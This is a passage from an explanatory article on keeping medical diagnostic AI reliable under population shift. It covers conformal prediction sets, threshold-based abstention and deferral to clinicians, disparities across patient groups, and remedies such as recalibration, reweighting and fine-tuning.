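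The study is still useful because the same upheaval affected its eight tasks very differently. Coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms but stayed at 99.9% for the sales office. Standard tests for distribution shift raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. A hospital that detects a shift in its patients therefore can't tell from the alarm alone whether its prediction sets still have the intended coverage.

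Coverage generally fell more when a model depended heavily on one input. Two of the models that failed relied mainly on the sales document number, and new documents have new numbers. Across 16 tasks, half from outside the supply chain, the rank correlation between this dependence and the loss of coverage was 0.85. The link was much weaker for neural networks and random forests, so a hospital could not use it to vet an image classifier.

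Lee also tried a method that keeps adjusting the threshold as true answers arrive. It restored much of the lost coverage, but in one task with 459 possible answers, the sets grew to include 74–89% of them.

### New thresholds from local cases

The most dependable repair is to repeat the procedure with labelled cases from the new hospital, which changes the threshold but not the model. When Mehrtens and colleagues reset the threshold using 1,000 images from the two new centres, coverage returned to its target. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did the same with 1,000 blood-cell images from an outside dataset. On another 1,000 images from that dataset, coverage was 90.2% for a 90% target and 94.6% for a 95% target. The sets also grew where the model was less sure, as intended. At the 95% target, 6.4% of the new sets listed two or more cell types, compared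 with none on the original data.

The local cases must represent the patients the model will see, so biopsied lesions alone would not be enough here either. A new threshold doesn't make the model more accurate. If the model can barely tell melanomas from benign lesions at the new clinic, most of its sets will have to list both. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with enough labelled cases might benefit more from using them to improve the model.

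### Weighting the old cases

A hospital without local diagnoses can sometimes reuse the original calibration cases by giving more weight to those that resemble its own patients. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by how much more common its input is in the target population:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

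The threshold is then the score at which the weights, added up from the smallest score, reach 90% of their total, which includes the new patient's weight. The hospital can estimate $w(x)$ from unlabelled records of its own patients.

The weighted guarantee holds only under covariate shift, where patients with the same inputs have the same chance of disease in both places. The weights must also be correct, and every kind of target patient must appear among the calibration cases.

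Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, which they resampled to create a known shift. Ordinary conformal prediction had an average coverage of 82.2% for a 90% target. Weighting with the true weights, which no hospital would have, raised the average to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from one trial to the next.

The extra variation arises because a few cases can carry much of the weight. The usual estimate of how many unweighted cases a weighted collection is worth is

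$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose the referral clinic has 1,000 calibration patients, 10 of them dark-skinned, and skin type is the only input whose distribution differs at the general clinic. Dark-skinned patients make up 1% of the referral clinic's population and 40% of the general clinic's, so each of the 10 gets a weight of 40 and every other patient gets 0.61. The 10 patients then carry 40% of the total weight, and the 1,000 weighted cases give only about as much precision as 61 unweighted ones. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) confirms that weighting generally makes coverage less dependable for any particular calibration set.

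Weighting did not change coverage in one test on medical data. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied a model that separates two subtypes of pancreatic cancer to patients from a different study. Coverage was 84.7% with or without weights, against a target of 95%. Most sets contained exactly one subtype, so coverage could not be much higher than the model's accuracy.

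When prevalence changes, the weights should depend on the diagnosis instead of the input. A hospital that knows its prevalence from past records can weight or resample the calibration cases to match it.

### Separate thresholds and small groups

To make the 90% guarantee hold within a particular group, a hospital can run the whole procedure on that group's calibration cases alone and use the resulting threshold only for that group. It can do the same for diagnoses by computing one threshold from melanomas and another from benign lesions, then comparing each candidate diagnosis with its own threshold. Thresholds by diagnosis also remain valid when only prevalence changes, because melanomas that look the same as before have the same spread of scores however common they are.

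Each threshold needs its own calibration cases, which is a problem for small groups. Of 1,000 consecutive patients at the general clinic, only about 8 are dark-skinned people with melanoma. For a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores. The clinic would therefore have to include melanoma in every dark-skinned patient's set, which is safe but rules out melanoma for none of them. With 10 such melanomas, the threshold is the largest of the 10 scores, so a single unusual lesion can determine it. As the table above shows, true coverage could then be as low as 69%.

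Small groups get very wide or unstable prediction sets, and dividing patients further by age or sex makes this worse. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) had enough cases to calibrate each group separately because it divided skin images only by collection. It set aside 1,488 images from mostly white patients and 985 from Asian patients.

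#### Grouping by a missing measurement

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) groups patients by whether their record contains a particular measurement, the one whose recording varies most between hospitals, and computes a separate threshold for each group. Both groups are usually large, and a hospital can always tell which one a patient belongs to. The paper's models predict death in intensive care, but the method would also work for diagnosis.

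The researchers tested three models on records from 82 hospitals and from six care units in another hospital. In each comparison, they took whichever of the two groups had coverage further from 90% and measured the gap. Separate thresholds reduced this gap in all six comparisons, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

The improvement mostly disappeared when they examined hospitals one at a time, using the 76 of the 82 that had been test sites at least once. It shrank to less than half a point for two of the models, and the third did slightly worse than with a single threshold. Pooling patients from several hospitals can hide errors in coverage at individual hospitals. If the target is 90%, and coverage is 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is exactly 90% and shows no error.

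You et al. also found a more serious failure. For one model, overall coverage was 89.5%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had death in their prediction set. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so these errors barely affected overall coverage. Setting separate thresholds by outcome and predicted risk raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but the sets then included both death and survival for 63.7% of all patients.

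#### Stochastic grouping

Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, try to help small groups by letting patients share calibration cases. Instead of assigning each patient to one group, their method learns a few typical patterns of scores, $F_1, \dots, F_K$, and describes each patient as a mixture of them:

$$\hat{F}(s \mid x) = \sum_{k} w_k(x)\,F_k(s).$$

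The mixture converts the patient's score into a percentile. Suppose a score of 0.5 is higher than 95% of scores in an easy pattern and 60% of scores in a hard one. For a patient whose mixture is half of each, a score of 0.5 is at the 77.5th percentile. The method then applies the usual procedure to the percentiles, so a high score counts for less in patients who are hard to diagnose.

On breast tissue images with four diagnoses, the average gap between each diagnosis's coverage and the 90% target fell from 15.7 to 6.2 percentage points, and the average set shrank from 2.9 diagnoses to 2.2. But Zhong and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their test patients came from the same population as the calibration cases. Their guarantee still requires exchangeability, and the experiments don't show whether the gains would hold in a new hospital.

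### Coverage as an alarm

Eniolade suggests treating a fall in coverage as a warning. A hospital that sees coverage fall from 97% to 22% knows that the model is being used outside the population it was calibrated for. A drop that large would be obvious after a few dozen patients.

However, nobody can tell whether a set contains the true diagnosis until that diagnosis is known. For some conditions, a laboratory test provides it within days, but a benign-looking lesion at the general clinic may need months of follow-up. Without diagnoses, the clinic can monitor only the size of the sets, which hardly changed in the eye-disease study while coverage fell by 25 points.

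Even if the clinic knew every diagnosis, overall coverage can be high while the most important failure goes undetected. In the earlier example, overall coverage rose from 90% to 99% at the general clinic, although the sets for half the melanomas did not include melanoma. The clinic would have to track coverage of melanomas separately, and it sees only about 100 a year.

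## Setting a rule for when the model gives no answer

If a model is likely to be wrong about a patient, the hospital can have it abstain and leave the diagnosis to a clinician. Abstaining takes up a specialist's time and can delay treatment, so setting a good rule means weighing these drawbacks against the harm of a wrong answer.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow set out the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Count the cost of a wrong diagnosis as 1 and the cost of a referral as $c$. If the most probable diagnosis has probability $p_{\max}$, giving that answer has an expected cost of $1-p_{\max}$. The model should abstain when a referral would cost less:

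$$c < 1 - p_{\max}.$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where a model with two possible diagnoses answers only if one of them has a probability above 80%. If $c$ is 0.5 or more, such a model never abstains, because one diagnosis always has a probability of at least 50%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets $c$ differ from case to case. A hospital could then set a higher $c$ for referring a patient who lives three hours from the nearest specialist.

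Missing a melanoma does more harm than removing a harmless mole, so the skin clinic needs a separate cost for each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability of melanoma, $C_M$ the cost of missing one, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_R$ the cost of a referral. Answering "benign" has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, and answering "melanoma" costs $(1-p)\,C_F$. A referral is cheaper than either when

$$\frac{C_R}{C_M} < p < 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_F}.$$

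If the three costs are 100, 5 and 1, the clinic should refer every lesion with a probability between 1% and 80%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are right. At the invented general clinic they are wrong, because melanoma is much rarer there than at the referral clinic. A lesion to which the model gives a 90% chance of being melanoma really has a 42% chance, so the clinic should refer it, but under the rule the model answers "melanoma". A lesion to which the model gives 5% really has a chance of about 0.4%, so "benign" would be a safe answer, but under the rule the clinic refers it.

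The clinic can correct the probabilities before applying the rule, or choose the two thresholds that give the lowest total cost on its own labelled cases. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the second method is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has worked better on real data. The same costs apply if an OOD score or a prediction set with more than one diagnosis triggers the referral.

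### Accuracy and answer rate

The answer rate is the share of cases on which the model answers. To see how much accuracy a hospital gains by lowering this rate, analysts rank labelled cases by confidence and calculate accuracy for the most confident 10%, the most confident 20% and so on. If confidence is informative, accuracy rises as the answer rate falls. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains that, for an answer rate of 80%, the usual threshold is the confidence level below which 20% of cases held back from training fall.

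*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this kind for a move between countries. Models learn to detect diabetic eye disease from 35,126 American photographs, then diagnose 2,929 photographs taken in India with different equipment. The test refers the images the model is least certain about to an expert, scores the model on the rest and repeats this for every referral rate, which gives a curve of score against referral rate. A hospital needs this curve for its own patients, because a threshold at which the model answers 80% of cases in one place may lead it to answer 60% or 95% in another.

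Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the best point on the curve. At the general clinic, where 2% of patients have melanoma, a model that always answered "benign" would be 98% accurate. The clinic should count each kind of mistake and multiply it by its cost. This invented example uses the costs given above and assumes that specialists diagnose every referred patient correctly:

| Answer rate | Melanomas missed per 1,000 patients | False alarms | Referrals | Accuracy of the answers | Total cost |
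|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 98 | 0 | 90% | 690 |
| 80% | 1 | 30 | 200 | 96% | 450 |
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 500 | 98% | 550 |

Accuracy is highest at an answer rate of 50%, but the total cost is lowest at 80%. If specialists were scarcer and each referral cost 3 instead of 1, answering every case would give the lowest total cost. A real clinic would need far more than 1,000 patients to produce this table.

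### How abstention can make a group worse off

Overall figures can hide harm to a smaller group. Suppose a hospital gives its model a confidence threshold, with these results:

| | Patients | Correct with no abstention | Answered with the threshold | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 810 (90%) | 750 | 720 (96%) |
| Minority | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 870 (87%) | 810 | 750 (93%) |

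Overall accuracy rose from 87% to 93%, but accuracy for minority patients fell from 60% to 50%. The threshold withheld 40 answers about minority patients, 30 of them correct. For this group, the model was right more often when its confidence was low.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found similar effects in five real datasets in which a shortcut was known to mislead models. One had 156,848 chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lung. As with a collapsed lung, a model can learn to recognise the chest tube instead of the disease and miss patients who don't have a tube yet.

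Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results varied:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- On the X-rays, photographs of birds and online comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

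The researchers also calculated how the worst group would have fared if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread at random across all the groups. The real models did worse for that group. They found similar results when they measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout.

#### Why confidence can mislead for one group

Jones and colleagues explain these results by giving each case a margin, $m$. The margin equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale where 0 stands for a probability of 50% and 1 for about 88%. A threshold $\tau$ removes every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which leaves

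$$\text{accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}.$$

Suppose that each group's margins follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 1:

| Average margin | Standard deviation | Accuracy with no abstention | Answer rate | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| −0.25 | 1 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

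Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the normal, abstention steadily raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%. But a weaker group can improve and still fall further behind. In the table, the gap between the group that starts at 84% and the group with an average margin of 0.25 grows from 24 to 28 points.

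The model's accuracy on minority patients in the hospital example started at 60% and still fell, so its margins for those patients can't be normally distributed. They must include more confident mistakes than a normal distribution would. Jones and colleagues found a long tail of such mistakes in the worst-performing groups of the bird and X-ray data.

Abstention worked much better when the model was about equally accurate across groups to begin with. The researchers achieved this with a training method that minimises the loss for the worst-off group. Answering fewer cases then consistently raised accuracy for the worst group, although small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. The method requires a group label for each training patient. The researchers chose datasets with known shortcuts, so their results show what can happen when a model relies on a shortcut, but not how often this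 happens in hospitals.

If local tests show that the model's confident answers for some group are no more reliable than its less confident ones, raising the confidence threshold for that group will not help. The hospital would do better to leave all those patients to clinicians until it has a more reliable model.

### Groups that the model refuses more often

The model may also answer too rarely for small groups. O'Neill and Costello (2026) argue in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* that a model with a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest groups because there is less evidence about them. A standard estimate of a disease's frequency, after $K$ cases among $N$ people, is $(K+1)/(N+2)$. With no cases among 100 people the estimate is about 1%, but with no cases among 3 it is 20%. If the model can answer "healthy" only when the estimated risk is below 5%, it would do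 so for the larger group but give no answer for the smaller one.

This reasoning applies to models whose confidence reflects the amount of evidence. An ordinary neural network's confidence often doesn't, so it may make confident mistakes. The margins show which problem to expect. If a group's images contain weak or conflicting signs, its margins cluster around zero and the model often abstains. If a rule learned from other patients seems to fit the group but gives the wrong diagnosis, the model gives that diagnosis confidently. In the table of normal distributions, two groups start with 60% accuracy, but the model answers for 33% of one and 63% of the other.

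Both problems can affect the same group. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three vision-language models on photographs of land and water birds, some of them against the wrong background. They set one threshold for all the images, aiming for the models to answer 80% of them. When confidence was measured as the gap between the two highest scores, the answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. For one model, the worst group's error rate among the answered images was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% if the mistakes had been spread evenly.

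Using the highest score alone as the measure of confidence cut the gap in answer rates to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second collection of photographs, showing everyday things in six settings, this change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model it did no better than adding random noise to the confidence, which makes answer rates more equal only because the model then abstains partly at random. A hospital therefore has to compare both answer rates and error rates between groups. These photographs weren't medical, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to the gaps among patients.

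Eye-screening AI abstained too often in one study and too rarely in another. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI for diabetic eye disease, describes a study in which the AI rejected 36% of images as too poor to grade, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. In an Indian field study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders could not grade the images of 50 of 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. The AI rejected only 4 eyes, none of which had a cataract.

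#### Refusal as unequal service

Frequent refusals can be unfair even if every answer the model gives is correct. Suppose the general clinic, where 40% of patients have dark skin, had the answer rates from the hospital example: 60% for dark-skinned patients and 83% for everyone else. The model would give no answer for about 260 of every 1,000 patients, and 160 of those would have dark skin. If the patients without an answer had to wait for a specialist, dark-skinned patients would face most of the delay.

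In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine abstention under British discrimination law, using lending and criminal justice as cases. They argue that abstention creates a two-track service, in which some people get a decision made with the model's help and others do not. They consider it legally safer to show every prediction and put a yellow warning flag on the uncertain ones. They leave open whether the flag would improve decisions. There is some reason to doubt that it would in medicine, because clinicians tend to follow wrong predictions that they can see.

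### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule assumes a known penalty for a referral and does not account for whether the clinician would do better than the model on a particular case. Learned deferral estimates this from past cases, and can help only if the model and the clinician make different mistakes. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model classified 97.2% of wildlife photographs correctly and individual volunteers 96.1%. Always choosing whichever was right would have given 99.4%.

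Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, developed a system called CoDoC that works with an existing diagnostic model and leaves it unchanged. The procedure is:

1. Collect past cases with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis.
2. Estimate how common each score is among patients with the disease, and how often clinicians are right about them. Do the same for patients without the disease. Smooth the estimates, because few patients share exactly the same score.
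3. Choose a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity. Specificity gets the remaining weight, $1-\lambda$.
4. Defer to the clinician at every score $z$ where the clinician's advantage is positive.

The advantage can be written as

$$A(z) = \lambda\, p(z \mid \text{ill})\,[c_1(z) - m_1(z)] + (1-\lambda)\, p(z \mid \text{well})\,[c_0(z) - m_0(z)],$$

where $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the shares of ill and well patients with that score whom clinicians diagnose correctly, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the same shares for the model.

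For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the model clears everyone who scores below 0.5. About 10% of women with breast cancer and 5% of healthy women score near 0.4. The model misses all of these cancers, while clinicians find 70% of them and correctly clear 90% of the healthy women. The advantage is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0325, so CoDoC defers to the clinicians. Only 1% of women with cancer score near 0.05, compared with 60% of healthy women. Clinicians again find 70% of these cancers but raise false alarms for 5% of the healthy women. The advantage is 0.0035 − 0.015 = −0.0115, so the model answers.

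#### Results for CoDoC

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third sometimes settles disagreements. When CoDoC sent only some cases to these readers, the number of women called back for more tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000, while the share of cancers found stayed the same. The average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

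CoDoC also worked in a new population, but only after local tuning. The researchers tested the same mammography model at a US screening centre that had supplied none of its training data, and its accuracy fell. They then tuned the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. Compared with the centre's single readers, the tuned system could raise specificity by 3.2 percentage points without losing sensitivity, with 55% fewer human readings. A different setting raised sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 0.4 to 13.2.

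CoDoC deferred more often for British women over 70, although age was not one of its inputs. The model had much lower specificity than human readers for these women. Deferral recovered much of the loss but did not do better than the readers alone. A small group may benefit less because the rule depends only on the model's score. If a confident score is wrong for a few patients but right for most others who receive it, CoDoC will use the model's answer for all of them.

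In tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, deferring to radiologists improved specificity for three of five commercial AI systems. It gained almost nothing for the other two, because they were so much better than the radiologists. The researchers checked this by fitting the deferral rule to the test cases themselves, which gives the best result any rule based on these scores could achieve, and there was still little improvement. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

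In a later study of liver scarring, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early disease. A system that chose between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

CoDoC's results come from a simulation that combined past records. The simulation assumes that clinicians will do as well on deferred cases as they did before, without a model.

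### How clinicians respond when the model abstains

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, which can be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination of these. For each patient, they decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids.

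Everyone treated three patients without AI and then six with it. At random, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the researchers hid the predictions that were usually wrong and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood that a deferral said nothing about whether the patient had the condition. The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI was usually wrong:

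| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing wrong predictions led clinicians to overtreat and undertreat more often. Withholding those predictions brought overtreatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still left 42% of the conditions that needed treatment untreated, compared with 31% when they had no AI. Undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients.

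The rise in undertreatment was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% was not. The researchers did not directly test the apparent recovery from 50% to 55%. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain part of the change from that baseline, but it can't explain differences between the two randomised groups.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

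The experiment was an online survey, so clinicians might behave differently with real patients. Its design also favored abstention, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would still show some of the wrong ones.

### Wording a refusal

Bondi and colleagues had found a more encouraging response to deferral. Participants judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, and the AI had deferred on every photograph. Each participant saw some photographs with the AI's prediction, some with a notice that it had deferred, some with both and some with neither. Participants were more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

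This supports hiding the model's guess when it abstains. It is consistent with the clinical experiment because the wildlife participants answered only one question per image, so they had no other predictions to distract them. A skin model that covers only melanoma is closer to the wildlife task, while a chest X-ray model that reports some findings and withholds others is closer to the clinical one.

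Neither experiment compared different wordings of a refusal in medicine, but what went wrong suggests that a notice should name the condition and say that it remains possible. "Pneumonia not assessed. This is not evidence against pneumonia" is harder to misread than a blank space or a general statement that the model defers.

The notice should also give the reason if the system knows it, because the right response depends on the reason. If the photograph is blurred, the clinician should retake it. If nobody has tested the model on the patient's group, the clinician should make the diagnosis without it. If the case is ambiguous, the patient needs a different test. O'Neill and Costello give the example of 100 people with identical records, exactly 50 of whom have the condition.

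### Whether a specialist can take the case

A refusal protects the patient only if someone else makes the diagnosis. If the general clinic sees 5,000 patients a year and the model answers for 80% of them, the clinic refers the other 1,000, or about 19 a week. A dermatologist with room for 10 a week would have a backlog of 480 patients after a year. Before setting the threshold, the clinic should work out how many referrals its specialists can handle.

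If referral places are limited, a patient with a more confident prediction should sometimes be referred before one with a less confident prediction. With the costs used earlier, the lowest-cost answer for a lesion with a 50% chance of melanoma is to treat it as melanoma, at an expected cost of 2.5. A referral costs 1, so it saves 1.5. For a lesion with a 5% chance, the lowest-cost answer has an expected cost of 4.75, so a referral saves 3.75. The second patient should be referred first, even though the model is 95% confident that the lesion is benign.

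Patients whose images cannot be graded may be left without a diagnosis. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first eye screening images could not be graded. At their next screening, 10% had eye disease and 28% again had ungradable images. The programme offers a direct eye examination when photographs fail, but its central database did not routinely record the results at the time, so the study may have missed some diagnoses. People with ungradable images had an average age of 72 and were older than those screened successfully. A hospital that lets a model abstain should record what happens to each patient for whom the model gives no answer, including how long they waited and whether anyone made a diagnosis.

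## Adapting the model to the new population

Once a hospital knows why a model does worse on its patients, it can choose a remedy for that cause. The first remedies in the table do not change the model's parameters and need little local data. The later ones involve retraining the model, usually with the developer's help.

| Remedy | Data it needs | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | The local frequency of the disease | Risks that are wrong because the disease is more or less common |
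| New threshold | A few hundred local cases with diagnoses | Too many missed cases or too many false alarms |
| Recalibration | The same, with more patients who have the disease | Risks that are consistently too high, too low or too extreme |
| Importance weighting | The local mix of patients, and the training data | A different mix of patients, if every kind appears in the training data |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of local cases with diagnoses | New equipment, a different definition, disease that looks different |
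| Worst-group training | Training data that records each patient's group | Poor results in a group that the average loss neglects |
| Removing group or site information | Training data that records group or site | Shortcuts |
| Synthetic images | Real examples to imitate | Too little variety in the training images |
| New data collection | Cases from the missing groups | Groups that are absent or very rare |

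### Correcting for prevalence

If only prevalence has changed, the hospital can correct each score by multiplying its odds by the factor described at the start. For the move from the invented referral clinic (20% melanoma) to the general clinic (2%), that factor is about 0.08. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, which become about 0.33 to 1, or a probability of about 0.25. The clinic can estimate its prevalence from past records, but the estimate has to be reasonably good. For the same score, the correct probability would be 0.14 if the true prevalence were 1%, and 0.40 if it were 4%.

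One correction may not suit every group. Melanoma makes up 10% of the referral clinic's images of dark skin and about 20% of the rest. Suppose the model has learned this difference and the melanoma rate at the general clinic is 2% in both groups. A score of 0.80 for a dark-skinned patient should then become 0.42, because the odds of melanoma fell less in that group. The overall correction would understate this patient's risk by almost half.

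### New thresholds and recalibration

If the clinic needs only a yes or a no, it can move the threshold and leave the probabilities as they are. To act on a true risk of 10%, the general clinic would set the threshold on the uncorrected score at 0.58. A hospital with labelled local cases can use them to choose the threshold, as it would have to with Epic's sepsis model. A new threshold doesn't change how well the model separates ill patients from healthy ones.

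Recalibration corrects the probabilities using local cases with known diagnoses. The usual method works on the logarithm of the odds and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Changing $a$ moves every risk up or down, and changing $b$ makes the risks more or less extreme. The prevalence correction above is the case with $a = -2.5$ and $b = 1$. With two diagnoses, temperature scaling is the case with $a = 0$ and $b = 1/T$. If the model is also overconfident at the general clinic, so that $b$ is 0.7, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.18 instead of 0.25, and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.67 instead of 0.89.

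These numbers are hard to estimate when the disease is rare. In 1,000 consecutive patients with 20 melanomas, the 95% interval for $a$ alone means the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in either direction. For the 8 melanomas in dark-skinned patients, the factor is at least 2. If the scores no longer separate melanomas from benign lesions in some group, recalibration will give everyone in it a risk close to the average.

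### Weighting the training cases

When the mix of patients has changed, the developer can retrain the model with importance weights, calculated in the same way as the weights for prediction sets. Each of the 100 images of dark skin among the referral clinic's 10,000 again gets a weight of 40, and each of the other 9,900 gets 0.61. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(100 \times 40 + 9{,}900 \times 0.606)^2}{100 \times 40^2 + 9{,}900 \times 0.606^2} \approx 611.$$

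The 10,000 weighted images give about as much precision as 611 unweighted ones. One photograph of dark skin now counts as much as 66 others, so a single wrong label can noticeably change what the model learns. Weaker weights cost less:

| Weighted share of dark-skinned patients | Unweighted images of equal value |
|---|---|
| 1% (no weighting) | 10,000 |
| 10% | 5,500 |
| 20% | 2,150 |
| 40% | 611 |

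If the developer instead collected 900 more photographs of dark-skinned patients and then weighted this group to 40% of the data, the weighted data would provide about as much information as 5,100 images. If the original data had no dark-skinned patients, weighting could not help them.

Weighting the images can also have little effect on a large neural network. If the network already fits all 100 images almost perfectly, their loss is close to zero and stays small even when multiplied by 40. The network may still be wrong about new dark-skinned patients.

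The developer also has to decide how to group patients. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, trained four networks on each of two public collections of skin images. Before any reweighting, the average gap in sensitivity between skin tones was 21 percentage points with three categories of tone and 29 with six. Weighting by six categories widened the gap for two of the networks. Giving each image its own weight, based on how often the model was right at that skin tone, produced steadier results, although one network responded inconsistently. Both collections have few images of dark skin, and the researchers tested on images from the same collections, so the results don't show how well reweighting would work at a new clinic.

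Helping one group can also harm another. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which adapts models that describe medical images in words, reports that reweighting and resampling often improved results for one attribute, such as age, but worsened them for the others. Some methods in its comparison had small gaps between groups largely because their overall performance was much worse. A hospital should therefore look at each group's results as well as the gaps between groups.

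### Fine-tuning on local cases

Fine-tuning can adjust the model to a different camera or to a form of disease that was rare in the training data. The developer can retrain only the final layer, train a small number of added parameters, or update the whole network. Updating more parameters allows bigger changes but makes it easier for the model to memorise a small set of local cases.

A hospital can leave a model unchanged, update part of it or update all of it, and no option is reliably the best. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking of the three options. Only 173 of the studies (24.5%) had a confirmed independent external validation, and 10 (1.4%) reported on calibration or uncertainty. A hospital has to compare the options on its own cases, and should recalibrate the model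 afterwards.

The general clinic would struggle to do this for its smaller groups. Even if melanoma is equally common in both groups, the clinic sees only about 40 melanomas on dark skin a year. If it keeps half for testing, it has about 20 for training.

Fine-tuning can widen gaps between groups even when it raises average accuracy. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) compared chest X-ray models that link images and text, and found that fine-tuning and transfer to new data made all of them less fair. Before further training, an earlier method, FairCLIP, reduced racial disparities by 34% relative to the standard model. After transfer, it reduced them by only 14%, while the paper's own method still reduced them by 32%.

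### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of the average loss, the developer can minimise the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. In practice the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with higher losses after every step, and then updates the model. In the example at the start, halving the loss on dark-skinned patients barely changed the average. Here it halves the quantity that the developer is minimising, so training now favours that improvement.

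The method needs enough correctly labelled data from the group. If the group includes only 10 melanomas, a network can memorise them, which brings the group's training loss close to zero while the network still makes errors on new patients. If the group's loss is high because its labels are wrong, the method pushes the model to learn the wrong labels.

### Removing information about the group or site

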